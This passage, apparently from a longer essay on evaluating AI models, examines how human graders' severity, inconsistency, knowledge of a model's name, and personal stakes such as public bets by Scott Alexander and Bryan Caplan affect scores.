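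This is an extreme case. The five chatbots' average scores ranged from 3.92 to 4.08, and when answers are that similar, even careful graders will disagree about which are better. The graders shared a rubric, but their backgrounds were in engineering and language processing, and financial analysts might have agreed more. Still, evaluators often compare models that are close in quality, and the choice of grader matters most in those comparisons.

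### A century of exam marking

Schools had the same problem long before AI. In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent copies of two pupils' English papers to 200 American high schools and analysed the marks of 142 teachers. *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (Brimi, 2011) reports that the marks out of 100 spanned 37 points for one paper and 44 for the other. The pupil's own teacher had passed one of the papers, but 22 of the other teachers failed it. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) describes the study slightly differently, with marks from 50 to 98 for a single paper.

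Teachers trained on the same marking system still gave widely different marks in Brimi's study of a Tennessee school district. Brimi asked 90 teachers who had attended at least two days of lessons on the system to devise a 100-point rubric from it and mark the same essay with that rubric, though not all of them wrote one. The 73 marks given out of 100 ranged from 50 to 96, with a standard deviation of 9.6. Ten teachers gave the essay an A and six failed it. The essay argued against abortion, so some teachers may have been marking the opinion. They also shared the headings from their training but could decide how many points each was worth.

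These spreads reflect more than differences in severity. Each of Brimi's teachers marked one essay, so the 9.6 points also include the teacher's reaction to that essay, which would partly average out over a hundred essays. Starch tried to separate the causes in 1913. According to *What We Know About Grading*, differences between teachers' standards had some influence, but two other causes had more: teachers gave different weight to parts of a paper, such as content and form, and they couldn't reliably distinguish papers of nearly equal merit. In a later study, Starch made teachers sort work into five categories in fixed proportions, so that nobody could be harsh or generous overall. The average variation between teachers fell from 4.2 points to 2.8, so severity doesn't explain the remaining two thirds.

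How much marks vary depends on the marking rules as well as the subject. Starch and Elliott found that geometry marks varied more than English marks, contrary to their expectations, partly because some teachers deducted points for untidy work and others ignored it. With a detailed marking scheme, mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to mark. Meadows and Billington report that when examiners re-marked British school exams from the late 1970s, the two sets of marks correlated at 0.98 or higher in mathematics, compared with 0.73 on one advanced English paper. Supervision also helps. Readers of College Board mathematics exams in the early 1920s worked together for several days "under the eyes of vigilant chiefs", according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Letters to the Editor*, and reached a high degree of reliability.

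These correlations don't rule out differences in severity, however, because a strict examiner's marks can rise and fall with a lenient one's.

### The same grader on another day

A single grader can at least check their own consistency by marking some answers twice. Results from such checks vary widely. At California State University, researchers included two essays in a large batch and had the same readers mark them again a year later on a six-point scale. Meadows and Billington report that the marks were identical in only 20% of cases and within one point in 58%, and one point could separate a pass from a fail.

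Translation evaluations show similar inconsistency over a shorter period. For *Error Span Annotation* (2024), annotators highlighted errors in machine translations and repeated the work two months later. They marked at least part of the same passage again in only 30% of cases. Locating an error seems to be harder than judging how good a translation is, so it may help to compare overall scores as well. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) does this by calculating how far annotators' scores differ, on average, from their own earlier scores on a 100-point scale.

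*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found much better consistency. Its annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some of the pairs again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order. The second rating was always within one point of the first. Different annotators were also within one point of each other about 80% of the time, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds, but annotators still clearly agreed with themselves more than with each other.

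For right-or-wrong marking, a grader's error rate can be estimated from how often they agree with themselves when marking the same answers twice. If a grader gives the wrong verdict at random on 10% of answers, both verdicts will be right or both wrong 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Random errors at this rate shrink a 20-point gap to 16 points, so if a repeat test shows 82% agreement, real differences between models may be larger than they look. This calculation doesn't account for mistakes that the grader makes both times, such as consistently misreading the rubric.

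A grader's severity can also drift, though Meadows and Billington call the evidence contradictory. In one study they describe, 16 examiners marked writing over seven days and then re-marked scripts from the first day. Ten of them had become significantly stricter or more lenient. In another study, drama judges all changed in severity over a month, novices the most and experts the least. Other studies found more stability, including a ten-year study in which most judges kept their own level of leniency despite being retrained before each session.

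The evidence on fatigue is also mixed. Examiners who marked university scripts in alphabetical order gave slightly more very high and very low grades in the second half of the alphabet, which could reflect tiredness or growing confidence. A later study of school exams found no important effect of when an examiner marked a script.

Order effects are better established. Student teachers gave average essays lower marks after reading five good ones than after five poor ones. Practising teachers did the same with science reports, and two reports of contrasting quality were enough to affect the next mark. Neither warning the markers nor giving them model essays removed the effect. In some experiments it faded after several essays, so a grader might reasonably mark a practice batch first and discard those marks.

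A grader's inconsistency can easily create a false difference between models. If a grader marks all of Model A's answers and then all of Model B's, any drift in strictness becomes part of the measured difference between them. Mixing the answers in random order spreads drift and fatigue across both models and requires no extra grading. This stops the inconsistency from favouring one model, though it doesn't make the grader any more consistent.

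### Estimating severity with a regression

With marks from more than one grader, statistical analysis can separate the effect of a strict grader from that of a weak model. Suppose grader 1 gives Model A 70% and Model B 60%, while grader 2 gives them 64% and 54%. Grader 2 is six points stricter, and A leads by ten points with either grader. If grader 2 had given 58% and 60% instead, that grader would still be six points stricter on average, but A would lead by ten points with grader 1 and trail by two with grader 2. Statisticians call this an interaction between grader and model, and it is what happened to Gemini.

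A regression does the same thing for thousands of marks at once and estimates how uncertain each effect is. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out a framework for this at the UK AI Security Institute. They designed it mainly for checking AI judges against people, but the equations treat both as graders. In simplified form, the model is

φ = average + grader effect + model effect + grader–model effect + question effect

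where φ is a position on a continuous scale of quality that nobody observes directly. Cutpoints divide that scale into the marks that graders can give, so a φ between the third and fourth cutpoints corresponds most naturally to a mark of 4. The regression estimates the cutpoints from the data along with the effects. This avoids assuming that the step from 3 to 4 means as much as the step from 9 to 10. The actual mark still varies at random around φ, since graders aren't perfectly consistent.

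The grader effect measures severity, and the model effect measures the difference in quality after adjusting for severity. The grader–model effect shows whether a grader favours one model, and the question effect shows whether some questions are harder than others. When there are many graders, Dubois and colleagues use partial pooling, which treats the graders' severities as draws from a common distribution. If someone has marked only ten answers, all harshly, their estimated severity is then closer to the group average than their marks alone would suggest, because ten answers are weak evidence that a grader is generally harsh.

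In a demonstration by Dubois and colleagues using simulated data, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which looks like complete disagreement. Alpha rose substantially after they removed each grader's average severity from the predicted marks, because the graders had mostly agreed about which answers were better but disagreed about how generous to be. This shows that the method can find such a pattern, but it doesn't show that real graders usually behave this way, and Mohsin's graders apparently didn't.

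A regression can't estimate severity from a single grader's marks, because a strict grader and a difficult test would produce the same low scores. Two graders aren't enough if one marks only Model A and the other only Model B; both have to mark some of the same answers. If severity drifts, an estimate from the first day may be wrong by the last, so the shared answers should come from the whole marking period, and the regression should include the date.

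## What knowing the model does to human graders

Severity and inconsistency affect a grader's marks even when the answers are unlabelled. When the grader can see which model wrote each answer, the name may also change the mark. A label effect is the difference that information about the source makes to the mark for the same text. Researchers measure it by giving one text to different people under different labels, or to some people with a label and others without. A single grader who already knows the sources can't run this test on themselves.

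### How a name can change a mark

A grader's expectations of a model can decide how they score an ambiguous answer. If a model answers the scurvy question with "not eating enough fresh fruit", a grader who thinks highly of it will probably assume that it knew about vitamin C and worded its answer loosely. The same words from a model with a poor reputation look more like a guess. Either reading is defensible, because reputation is real evidence about what a model knows. But the test is supposed to measure that knowledge afresh, and a grader who uses reputation to interpret unclear answers lets earlier judgments of the model affect the new score.

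Expectations can also change how hard the grader looks for errors. In Yeadon and colleagues' study of physics solutions, 24 of the 237 solutions reached the correct answer through a false step. Suppose a distrustful grader catches 80% of those steps and a trusting one catches 50%. The distrustful grader would pass about 5 of the 24 solutions and the trusting one 12, a difference of three percentage points in the pass rate for the whole set.

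A grader who finds an error must still decide how much it matters. A wrong date in a good answer looks like a slip if the model is usually right and like ignorance if it isn't, so the grader penalizes the stronger model less. But a grader who expects a lot from a model may also be annoyed when it gets something easy wrong, and mark it down more than a model they expected less from.

If a grader knows only that an AI wrote an answer, a general dislike of AI works much like severity in a comparison between models. It distorts the result only if some of the answers come from people. Knowing which model wrote each answer can cause differential error between the models.

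### The same model under another name

In the scoliosis study mentioned earlier, raters could see whether GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.0 had written each answer. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested how version names like these affect people's opinions. The researchers recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and gave each person one of six models to work with, three of OpenAI's GPT models and three of Anthropic's Claude models.

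Before starting, each participant saw a web page that gave a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, next to those of the other models in its family. A third of the participants read about the model they were about to use, a third read about a stronger one, and the rest read about a weaker one. Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might read about GPT-5. The participants then rated the model they expected to use.

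| Description of the model | Perceived intelligence (1–7) | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated | 5.46 | 4.21 |
| Accurate | 5.33 | 4.05 |
| Understated | 4.79 | 3.96 |

The gap in perceived intelligence between the overstated and understated groups was 0.66 standard deviations, which is fairly large for one web page. Most of the gap came from the understated description, which lowered the rating by 0.54 points compared with an accurate one. The overstated description raised it by only 0.13 points, which could easily be chance.

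Everyone then used the model for three tasks: trying to reproduce a picture, writing a message applying for a sales job, and making up funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Afterwards they rated the model again. Ratings fell in the overstated group and rose in the understated group, so the gap narrowed, but Morabito and colleagues report that it did not close on either scale. They give the changes but not the final averages, and the significance tests they describe cover the gap before use, so it is hard to say how much of the original 0.67-point gap remained.

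The design makes the remaining gap stronger evidence than it looks. Nobody can overstate the best model in a family or understate the worst, so two thirds of the overstated group were using a bottom-tier model and two thirds of the understated group a top-tier one. If the second set of ratings had followed the models' real abilities, the understated group's should have been higher.

The quality of participants' work depended on which model they actually used. GPT-5 marked each submission against a rubric, and each step up in the model's real tier raised the mark by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step up in the described tier, relative to the real one, raised it by 0.14 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Participants' changes of opinion had no detectable connection with these marks, but were associated with whether the model had met their expectations and how capable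 they had come to feel while using it.

That last finding is weaker than the others because the quality marks were noisy. Their correlation with human raters' marks was only 0.30, and the human raters agreed with one another no better. That much noise could have hidden a moderate link between good work and a better opinion of the model. But it doesn't explain why the description affected the ratings.

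Earlier researchers had compared effects of this kind to a placebo, the dummy pill that makes some patients feel better because they expect it to. Morabito and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Thomas Kosch and others that applied the word to AI. They also cite a 2023 paper by Pat Pataranutaporn and others, in which what people heard about an AI system beforehand changed how trustworthy they found it. In a 2019 paper by Ming Yin and others, a system's stated accuracy affected people's trust even though they could also observe how accurate it was.

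Morabito's participants gave an overall opinion of a model they had used, on scales such as "foolish" to "sensible". A grader who marks answers against a key has a firmer basis for judgment. But the participants' expectations came partly from a page they had just seen, while a professional evaluator may have spent months reading launch announcements and rankings. Regular chatbot users in the experiment were about as susceptible as everyone else.

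### Labels that say "human" or "AI"

Many more experiments have tested what happens when people learn that an AI wrote a text. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues collected 16,200 judgements from paid online workers. Each worker chose the better of two texts, one by a person and the other by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or a small Llama model, all long since superseded. Some pairs had no source labels, some had true ones, and some had the labels swapped, so the AI's text was labelled "Human Generated". The table shows how often workers chose the text that a person had actually written.

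| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing an encyclopaedia entry | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summarising a news article | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Arguing for an opinion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

The workers slightly preferred the AI's texts when they saw no labels, and on two of the three tasks they guessed which text was human-written no better than chance. When they saw labels, they preferred whichever text was labeled human-written. Replacing true labels with false ones changed about a third of all choices.

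The abstract's figure of "over 30%" for the preference for human-labelled text is a relative change. For rephrasing, the share rose from 48.8% to 64.8%, which is 16 percentage points, or about a third of the starting figure. A reader who took the 30% for percentage points would think the label's effect was about twice as large as it was.

Labels affect choices most in close contests like these, where they can decide the result, and may hardly matter when one answer is plainly better. If raters' impressions of which text is better follow a bell curve, the labels shifted the average impression about 0.4 standard deviations towards the human text. If 95% of raters preferred one text, the same shift against it would still leave 89% choosing it. A text with 99% support would keep 97%.

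A later experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It’s AI* (2025), 846 participants compared pairs of answers to popular questions from the question-and-answer sites Quora and Stack Overflow. One answer in each pair came from a person and the other from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama. Participants preferred the AI answers even when they could see the source, but by a smaller margin than when they couldn't.

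In the regression, seeing the source raised the log-odds of choosing the human answer by an estimated 0.109. If 30% of participants had chosen the human answer without labels, about 32% would have chosen it with them. Labels with as large an effect as those in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues would have raised that share to 45%.

Even the smaller effect is uncertain. Its reported standard error, 0.051, was calculated by grouping the data by gender, which is unreliable with so few groups. For 3,206 independent choices, the standard error would be at least about 0.07, and it is probably higher because most participants made several choices. That puts the effect about one and a half standard errors from zero, so chance could explain it.

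The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain some of the gap. In the later one, the AI answers were longer on average than the human ones, so participants may have chosen partly by length rather than source. Zhu's workers earned 42 to 60 cents a judgement, which may have encouraged them to hurry and rely on the label. Sixteen points is therefore not a reliable estimate of the normal size of a label effect.

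### A bonus for people or a penalty for AI

When raters compare two texts side by side, one labelled human and the other AI, a labelling effect could mean that they favoured the human label or that they marked down the AI label. To separate these two biases, an experiment has to show each text alone and include a group that sees no label.

One experiment varied what people knew about the source of the advertisements and campaign messages they rated. Professional writers from a large consulting firm wrote some of the texts, GPT-4 wrote others, and for the rest, one revised the other's draft. Of the 1,203 online participants, some knew nothing about the sources, some knew the four possible sources but not which one applied, and some knew the source of each text.

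Knowing that a person had written a text without AI raised satisfaction by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale and the price people would pay for the text by about 20%. Knowing that GPT-4 had been involved made no significant difference. Participants who knew only that experts were among the possible authors rated the experts' texts no higher than participants who knew nothing, so ratings rose only when people believed that an expert had written the text in front of them. Even when participants knew how each text had been produced, GPT-4's texts did as well as the professionals' or better.

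Sixteen experiments on creative writing bear on the opposite claim, that people penalise AI. The researchers had ChatGPT write poems and stories, then told participants that either ChatGPT or a person had written them. Ratings were usually lower under the ChatGPT label. In one experiment with 2,755 participants, the label lowered enjoyment but had no significant effect on ratings of quality or creativity. In most of the experiments everyone saw one label or the other, so the difference could again have come from the human label raising ratings rather than the ChatGPT label lowering them.

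Two of the sixteen bear on whether careful instructions would help. In one, half of the 3,590 participants were asked to judge a story's artistry and the other half its objective quality and coherence. The label had about the same effect in both halves. In the other, participants first read an article about how capable AI had become, but this did not detectably shrink the effect. A single grader shouldn't assume that resolving to be objective is enough to remove the label's effect.

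Perceived effort may partly explain why the label mattered in these experiments. Participants thought ChatGPT had put less effort into a text than a person would have, and in several experiments the penalty disappeared or reversed once the researchers adjusted for perceived effort. This doesn't prove that effort was the cause, since people who dislike a story may also decide that it took little work. If effort does matter, the finding may not carry over well to tests with an answer key, where graders have no reason to reward it.

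### Managers and research briefs

Business readers may care even less about effort. Yang, Allen and colleagues, in *GPT in the Loop* (2024), asked managers at a consulting firm to judge research briefs like those they used at work. Two junior analysts wrote four briefs without AI, then revised each one with ChatGPT. Every manager read both versions of two briefs. Only one of the two classrooms of managers knew which versions had been revised with ChatGPT.

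Disclosure helped here. Managers who knew the sources were willing to put about 13 percentage points more of either version of a brief into a client proposal. They also lowered their estimate of the time spent on the ChatGPT version by about a quarter relative to the other version, apparently without thinking less of it.

Disclosure may have helped by removing suspicion. Managers in the other classroom, who saw no label, still believed that the analysts had used ChatGPT for 77% of the briefs, whichever version they were reading. Leaving out the label therefore doesn't make a reader neutral.

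The trial is too small to settle much. Only 27 of the 45 managers finished, 16 with disclosure and 11 without. Each condition also had its own classroom, so any other difference between the rooms could have affected the results. Still, the managers were experienced and were judging work in their own field, and the label did not produce the penalty that the creative-writing experiments would suggest.

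### When there is an error to find

Most of these experiments asked people which text they preferred or how much they liked it. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, came closer to grading by using texts with known faults. They showed 505 online participants 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as the claim that a practice must be right because it is traditional. After reading a short introduction to fallacies, participants rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5.

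Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels. The labels attributed the comments to a person, an AI, a person helped by an AI, or an AI helped by a person. In fact, people had written all the comments with help from an AI.

| Label | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

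Sound comments scored about 3.8 under every label. A fallacy lowered a comment's score by roughly 1.4 points when there was no label, but by only about half a point under a human label. The human label therefore raised the scores of badly reasoned comments but not of sound ones. A grader with this bias would accept more wrong answers from a favoured source without accepting more right ones, so the source would gain most on the tasks where it made the most mistakes.

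Participants in the two groups that saw a person as the main author also worked faster, taking about 25 minutes over the comments compared with 28 in the other groups, or about six seconds less per comment. Nahar and colleagues explain this with the heuristic-systematic model, a theory from psychology. It holds that people rely on simple cues, such as whether the source seems credible, when a task is demanding or they lack the time or motivation to do it thoroughly. The shorter times fit the idea that trust makes people check less, but they don't prove it, because someone who has already decided to accept a comment for another reason will also finish sooner.

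Participants who saw a human label missed more of the fallacies than those who saw an AI label, but were about as confident in their ratings. A single grader therefore can't rule out a label effect by how confident they feel.

Ratings of fallacies differed by almost a full point between participants who saw no label and those who saw the label "human". That gap is surprisingly large, because readers usually assume that people write the comments under news stories, so the two groups should have behaved similarly. Perhaps readers in 2026 no longer make that assumption, or perhaps seeing the word "human" 32 times made participants think that it was meant to matter. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the figure.

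As in the experiment with advertisements, an AI label did no harm compared with no label. Nahar and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Isabel Gallegos and others whose title says that labelling messages as AI-generated "does not reduce their persuasive effects". A message can persuade someone who would still give it a low mark, so this isn't direct evidence about grading. But it does count against the idea that people automatically discount whatever an AI writes.

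### How much of this applies to benchmarks

The experiments were run in settings very different from benchmark grading. The participants were mostly members of the public, they usually gave opinions without an answer key, and the labels usually identified the author as human or AI without naming the model. Few studies test the case most relevant to single-grader evaluation, in which experts mark objective answers under different model names.

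There are good reasons to expect experts to do better. They can use their own knowledge to judge an answer, so they should rely less on its source. A chemist who knows a compound's boiling point, for example, doesn't need the model's name to tell whether the stated figure is right. Experts also know that well-regarded models make mistakes.

But experts also know more about the models' reputations, so they can infer more from a name. Experience also didn't protect practising teachers from the order effects described earlier. The heuristic-systematic model suggests that an expert tired from grading hundreds of long answers in a week would be more likely to look for a shortcut. Expertise probably reduces label effects much more on questions the expert can settle quickly than on others.

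The kind of answer probably matters more than the kind of grader. Short answers with a key leave little room for a label to work. In the earlier example of 170 short answers, eight were doubtful. Suppose the grader passes six of the eight when they come from a famous model and would pass only two if they came from an unknown one. The name is then worth four answers, or 2.4 percentage points. If the 170 outputs were two-page medical opinions and 60 of them were doubtful, the same leniency would be worth 30 answers, or 17.6 points. These pass rates are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any others:

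label effect on the score = share of doubtful answers × difference in how often the grader passes them

Long proofs and reports carry a further risk because the grader has to look for the errors. An answer can seem clear and still contain a false step on the second page that a trusting reader skims past. Such an answer is never counted as doubtful, so the formula understates the effect. Overall ratings of qualities such as helpfulness or insight have no answer key and most closely resemble the experiments, so they should show the largest label effects.

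The effect of a label also depends on which models are being compared. The names GPT-5 and GPT-3.5 create very different expectations, but the real difference between the models is so large that labels would exaggerate the gap without changing the order. Labels are most likely to change the order when equally good models have different reputations, as when a little-known company releases a model as good as the market leader's. Morabito's results suggest that low expectations may hurt a model more than high expectations help it, so the newcomer could lose more from its obscurity than the leader gains from its fame. However, those low expectations came from a page that gave the model poor scores, and a grader who has never heard of a model may have no expectations either way.

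A direct test would be simple to design but would require many answers. Researchers could give experts the same answers under different model names, have them mark each one against a key, and compare the marks. They would need about 100 doubtful answers under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference in how often graders pass doubtful answers. If only 5% of answers are doubtful, a test with two names would require marking 4,000 answers in total, and detecting a five-point difference would require sixteen times as many. A small test that finds no label effect on clear-cut answers is therefore weak evidence that there is none on doubtful ones. Researchers could avoid most of the marking by selecting doubtful answers beforehand and giving only those to the experts, with the names assigned at random.

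## When the grader has a stake in the result

A grader who knows which model wrote an answer may also want that model to do well or badly. They may have money, a reputation or a publicly defended opinion at stake. Bets about AI are a good place to look for the effect of these stakes on grading, because the two sides write down terms and often publish the answers, so others can check the grades. But the two sides usually differ in more than their stakes. One may be stricter, grade different answers or interpret the terms differently.

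### Scott Alexander's image bet

In June 2022 Alexander, the blogger who reran some of the GPT-3 prompts, bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image generators would learn to follow complicated instructions within three years. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw most things but often combined them wrongly, for example by putting lipstick on an astronaut instead of on the fox. The bet had five prompts:

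- stained glass of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that is carrying a key in its beak
- an oil painting in which a factory is the setting and a man looks at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

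The model would draw ten images for each of five prompts. Alexander would win if three of the prompts each had at least one image that was "correct in every particular". If he and Vitor disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, would decide.

Three months later Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He gave Google's Imagen three out of five, for the cat, the llama and the farmer. Imagen refused to draw people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as the farmer because he thought the switch had made a farmer harder to draw. In the same post he failed DALL-E 2 on that prompt because its farmer stood in front of the cathedral, and said he was being unkind. This looks like favouritism towards the model that would win him the bet. But he was also strict when leniency would have given him a second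 winner. Another Google model, Parti, got two prompts right in ten tries and a third in its eleventh image, and he left its score at two.

After readers objected, Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI models, asked ten of its raters to judge the Imagen pictures. Nine accepted the best cat, five accepted the best llama, and none accepted any of the farmers. Some who rejected the llama thought the bell was a globe, or that the robot might be holding it, and others thought the rider looked more like a teenager than a child.

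"Correct in every particular" sounds like a strict rule, but it doesn't say who has to be satisfied. Imagen's score depends on how one fills that gap:

| An image passes if | Prompts passed |
|---|---|
| all ten raters accept it | 0 |
| most raters accept it | 1 |
| at least half accept it | 2 |
| Alexander accepts it | 3 |

Even if the 5–5 split on the llama had counted as a pass, Alexander would therefore still have been one short of three. The fox might have been the third, since Surge acknowledged that he could have had higher-resolution images in which the lipstick was visible. But most of Surge's raters also doubted that the picture was a 3D render, so passing it would also have required overlooking the style.

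Surge had an interest too, because it sells ratings, and a story in which professional raters correct a well-known writer's judgment of some images is good advertising. It's less clear that Surge gained from failing Imagen, since the company called itself optimistic about AI and expected models to pass soon. In a separate test, Surge had 20 raters compare Imagen's pictures with new ones from DALL-E 2, without telling them which model had made which. The raters preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two, including the farmer. Alexander had scored the two models 3–0. The comparison suggests that he overestimated the gap, but it doesn't prove his marks wrong, because a model can be better than its rival and still fail the prompt.

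Alexander accepted the verdict and agreed to wait. In January 2024 Surge AI tried again with five raters and newer models. All 50 of Midjourney's images failed. DALL-E 3 passed on the cat and the farmer and came close on the fox. In one image the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut. In another the astronaut held the fox, but people who hadn't seen the prompt thought its "lipstick" looked like a tongue or a cherry. A single image with both details right would have won the bet.

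Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes how the bet ended. By December 2024, Imagen 3 had made images that Alexander scored three out of five, enough to win. He tried to get a second opinion from Surge's Edwin Chen, couldn't reach him, and let the bet run. On 1 June 2025 a reader generated images with ChatGPT 4o, and Alexander scored them five out of five. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, although Gwern had to allow for the picture's yellow tint to call the basketball red. That allowance didn't affect the result because four other prompts had passed, whereas the 2022 win had depended on the robot's hat.

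The terms were also easier to meet by chance than they sound, which would have been a problem even with a neutral grader. If a model gets one image in ten right, and its attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries and a 77% chance of passing three or more of the five prompts. Alexander later conceded that the earlier models had been getting some prompts right "by coincidence".

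### Bryan Caplan's exam

Bryan Caplan, an economics professor, gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 labour economics exam and marked it at 31 out of 100, a D. He was already sceptical of AI but had no money at risk. He later made a bet with Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI. *AI Bet!* sets out the terms. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterm exams to an AI that Barnett chooses. Caplan will mark the answers himself. If the AI gets an A on at least five exams, he pays Barnett $500. Otherwise, he keeps the $500 that Barnett paid him in advance. Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can't change a mark but can throw out an exam and substitute an earlier one.

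GPT-4 came out about two months later, and both men marked its answers to the autumn exam, on which an A started at 60. Barnett gave it 66 in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Caplan marked the answers from a different run in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* and gave it 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in his class.

| Question | Marks available | Barnett | Caplan |
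|---|---|---|---|
| Blackouts | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Productivity and jobs | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Licensing of mechanics | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Who gains from open borders | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Credit markets and education | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| IQ and returns to college | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Minimum wage | 20 | 8 | 17 |
| Immigration and productivity | 20 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 66 | 73 |

The totals differ by only seven points, but the differences on individual questions add up to 31. Much of that is because GPT-4 gave different answers in the two runs. On credit markets, it correctly answered "true" in Barnett's run and "false" in Caplan's. But on the last question, the two answers were nearly the same. Both used the same worked example, in which specialisation raises steel output from 4 units to 7 while meals fall from 2.5 to 2, and both called services a significant part of the economy. Barnett gave his 9 and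 Caplan gave his 15. On productivity, neither answer explained that living standards rise overall, but Barnett deducted marks for this and Caplan gave full marks.

Caplan, who had bet against AI, graded the most easily compared answers more generously than Barnett did. Barnett wrote that he had tried hard to copy Caplan's "nitpicky" style and that he had never taught the subject. He may have graded too harshly because he knew people would suspect him of leniency, so a publicly known stake might push a grader either way.

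Caplan used the same exam and the same scale both times, so his own severity can't explain the rise from D to A. The A didn't cost him $500, because the bet depends on six later exams. But he did give up his public position that AI was overrated, in front of readers who could see every answer and would have noticed an unfair mark. He also had a reputation for honest betting to protect, which probably mattered more to him than one exam.

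Caplan also considered whether GPT-4 had seen his earlier blog post, which included suggested answers, during training. To rule this out, he gave it an exam from a new course. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports a score of 74 out of 90, the highest in the class. One deduction shows a kind of stake unrelated to the bet. GPT-4 lost five of 15 marks on a question about universal basic income, partly because it failed to say that the point of an experiment would be to convince supporters that the policy is misguided. A reader complained that Caplan was taking off marks for disagreeing with his politics. Any such bias would affect students and models alike, and it would be in the answer key before marking began.

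The bet is still open, and neither man seems to have conceded. After the first A, Caplan put his chance of winning at 10–15%. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a prediction-market page from early 2025, listed it at 7%. Models have improved so much since then that even 7% now looks high.

### Other people judging their own bets

The mathematician Daniel Litt went further than Caplan and conceded before he had lost. In March 2025 he bet the AI entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu, at three-to-one odds, that AI would not be able to write top-quality mathematics papers on its own by 2030. In a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he described the standard as papers "I judge" to be comparable to the best few of 2025, so he was both bettor and judge. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported in August 2026 that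 he had given up the bet, which cost him $750, after OpenAI announced results on several long-standing problems. He said no AI paper had yet met the terms, but he expected one very soon.

A forecaster made a similar judgement in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) when she decided that AI had disproved her prediction that it couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She then looked more closely and found the matter more ambiguous. Both were ready to mark themselves wrong before the evidence required it. Their expectations about where AI was heading seem to have influenced them more than their wish to be right.

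The terms can also favor the side that isn't judging. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agrees to judge whether the world economy, in any year up to 2044, reaches four times its 2024 size or falls to half of it. Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it merely "plausible" that this happened. To keep his money, Caplan would have to call Karnofsky's case implausible, which is harder to do in public than calling it unproven.

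These examples can't show how often a stake changes a mark, because graders who rule against their own interests are more likely to write about it than graders who give a friend's model the benefit of the doubt.

### Retesting only the failures

A person with a stake can also influence a result by choosing what to test. When Alexander reran six prompts that GPT-3 had failed in 2020, he counted four correct answers, one questionable and one wrong. Davis and Marcus objected that he had tested only past failures, so he could detect improvement but not decline. When they ran the full list, they found that some correct answers had become wrong. For example, GPT-3 correctly answered in 2020 that a log with six frogs has seven after two leave and three join, but in 2022 it answered five.

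Retesting only the failures can even make an unchanged model look better. Suppose a model's answers vary from run to run, and it has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 prompts right. It fails about 50 on the first run. On a rerun of those 50, it passes about 25 and seems to have improved. A worse model, with a 40% chance on each prompt, would pass about 20 of the same 50 and also seem to be an improvement. The effect is smaller in practice because prompts differ in difficulty and the failed ones tend to be harder, but it remains even if every answer is graded perfectly.

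On the full list, the success rate rose only from 45% to 50%. But Marcus and Davis had picked those prompts to be difficult, so each side's selection suited its own argument. Whether Alexander's selection was a mistake depends on the claim being tested. If a critic says that this type of model can never solve a certain problem, rerunning that problem is the right test, and a reliable success refutes the claim. That success can't show how much the model has improved overall.

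### Researchers judging AI rivals

In some recent tests, the graders are researchers whose own work the AI is trying to match. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if for a leading AI conference, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). One AI paper got a 2 and the other a 1.

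The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They had spent months answering the same questions with their own methods, had worded the questions for the agents, and had helped set the budgets. They were also co-authors of the study. Stephan Rabanser, a member of its core team, had co-written one of the two human papers. Some of the core team were known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and a failure by the agents fits that view. Kirgis and colleagues discuss the reviewers' knowledge and the team's views as possible sources of bias.

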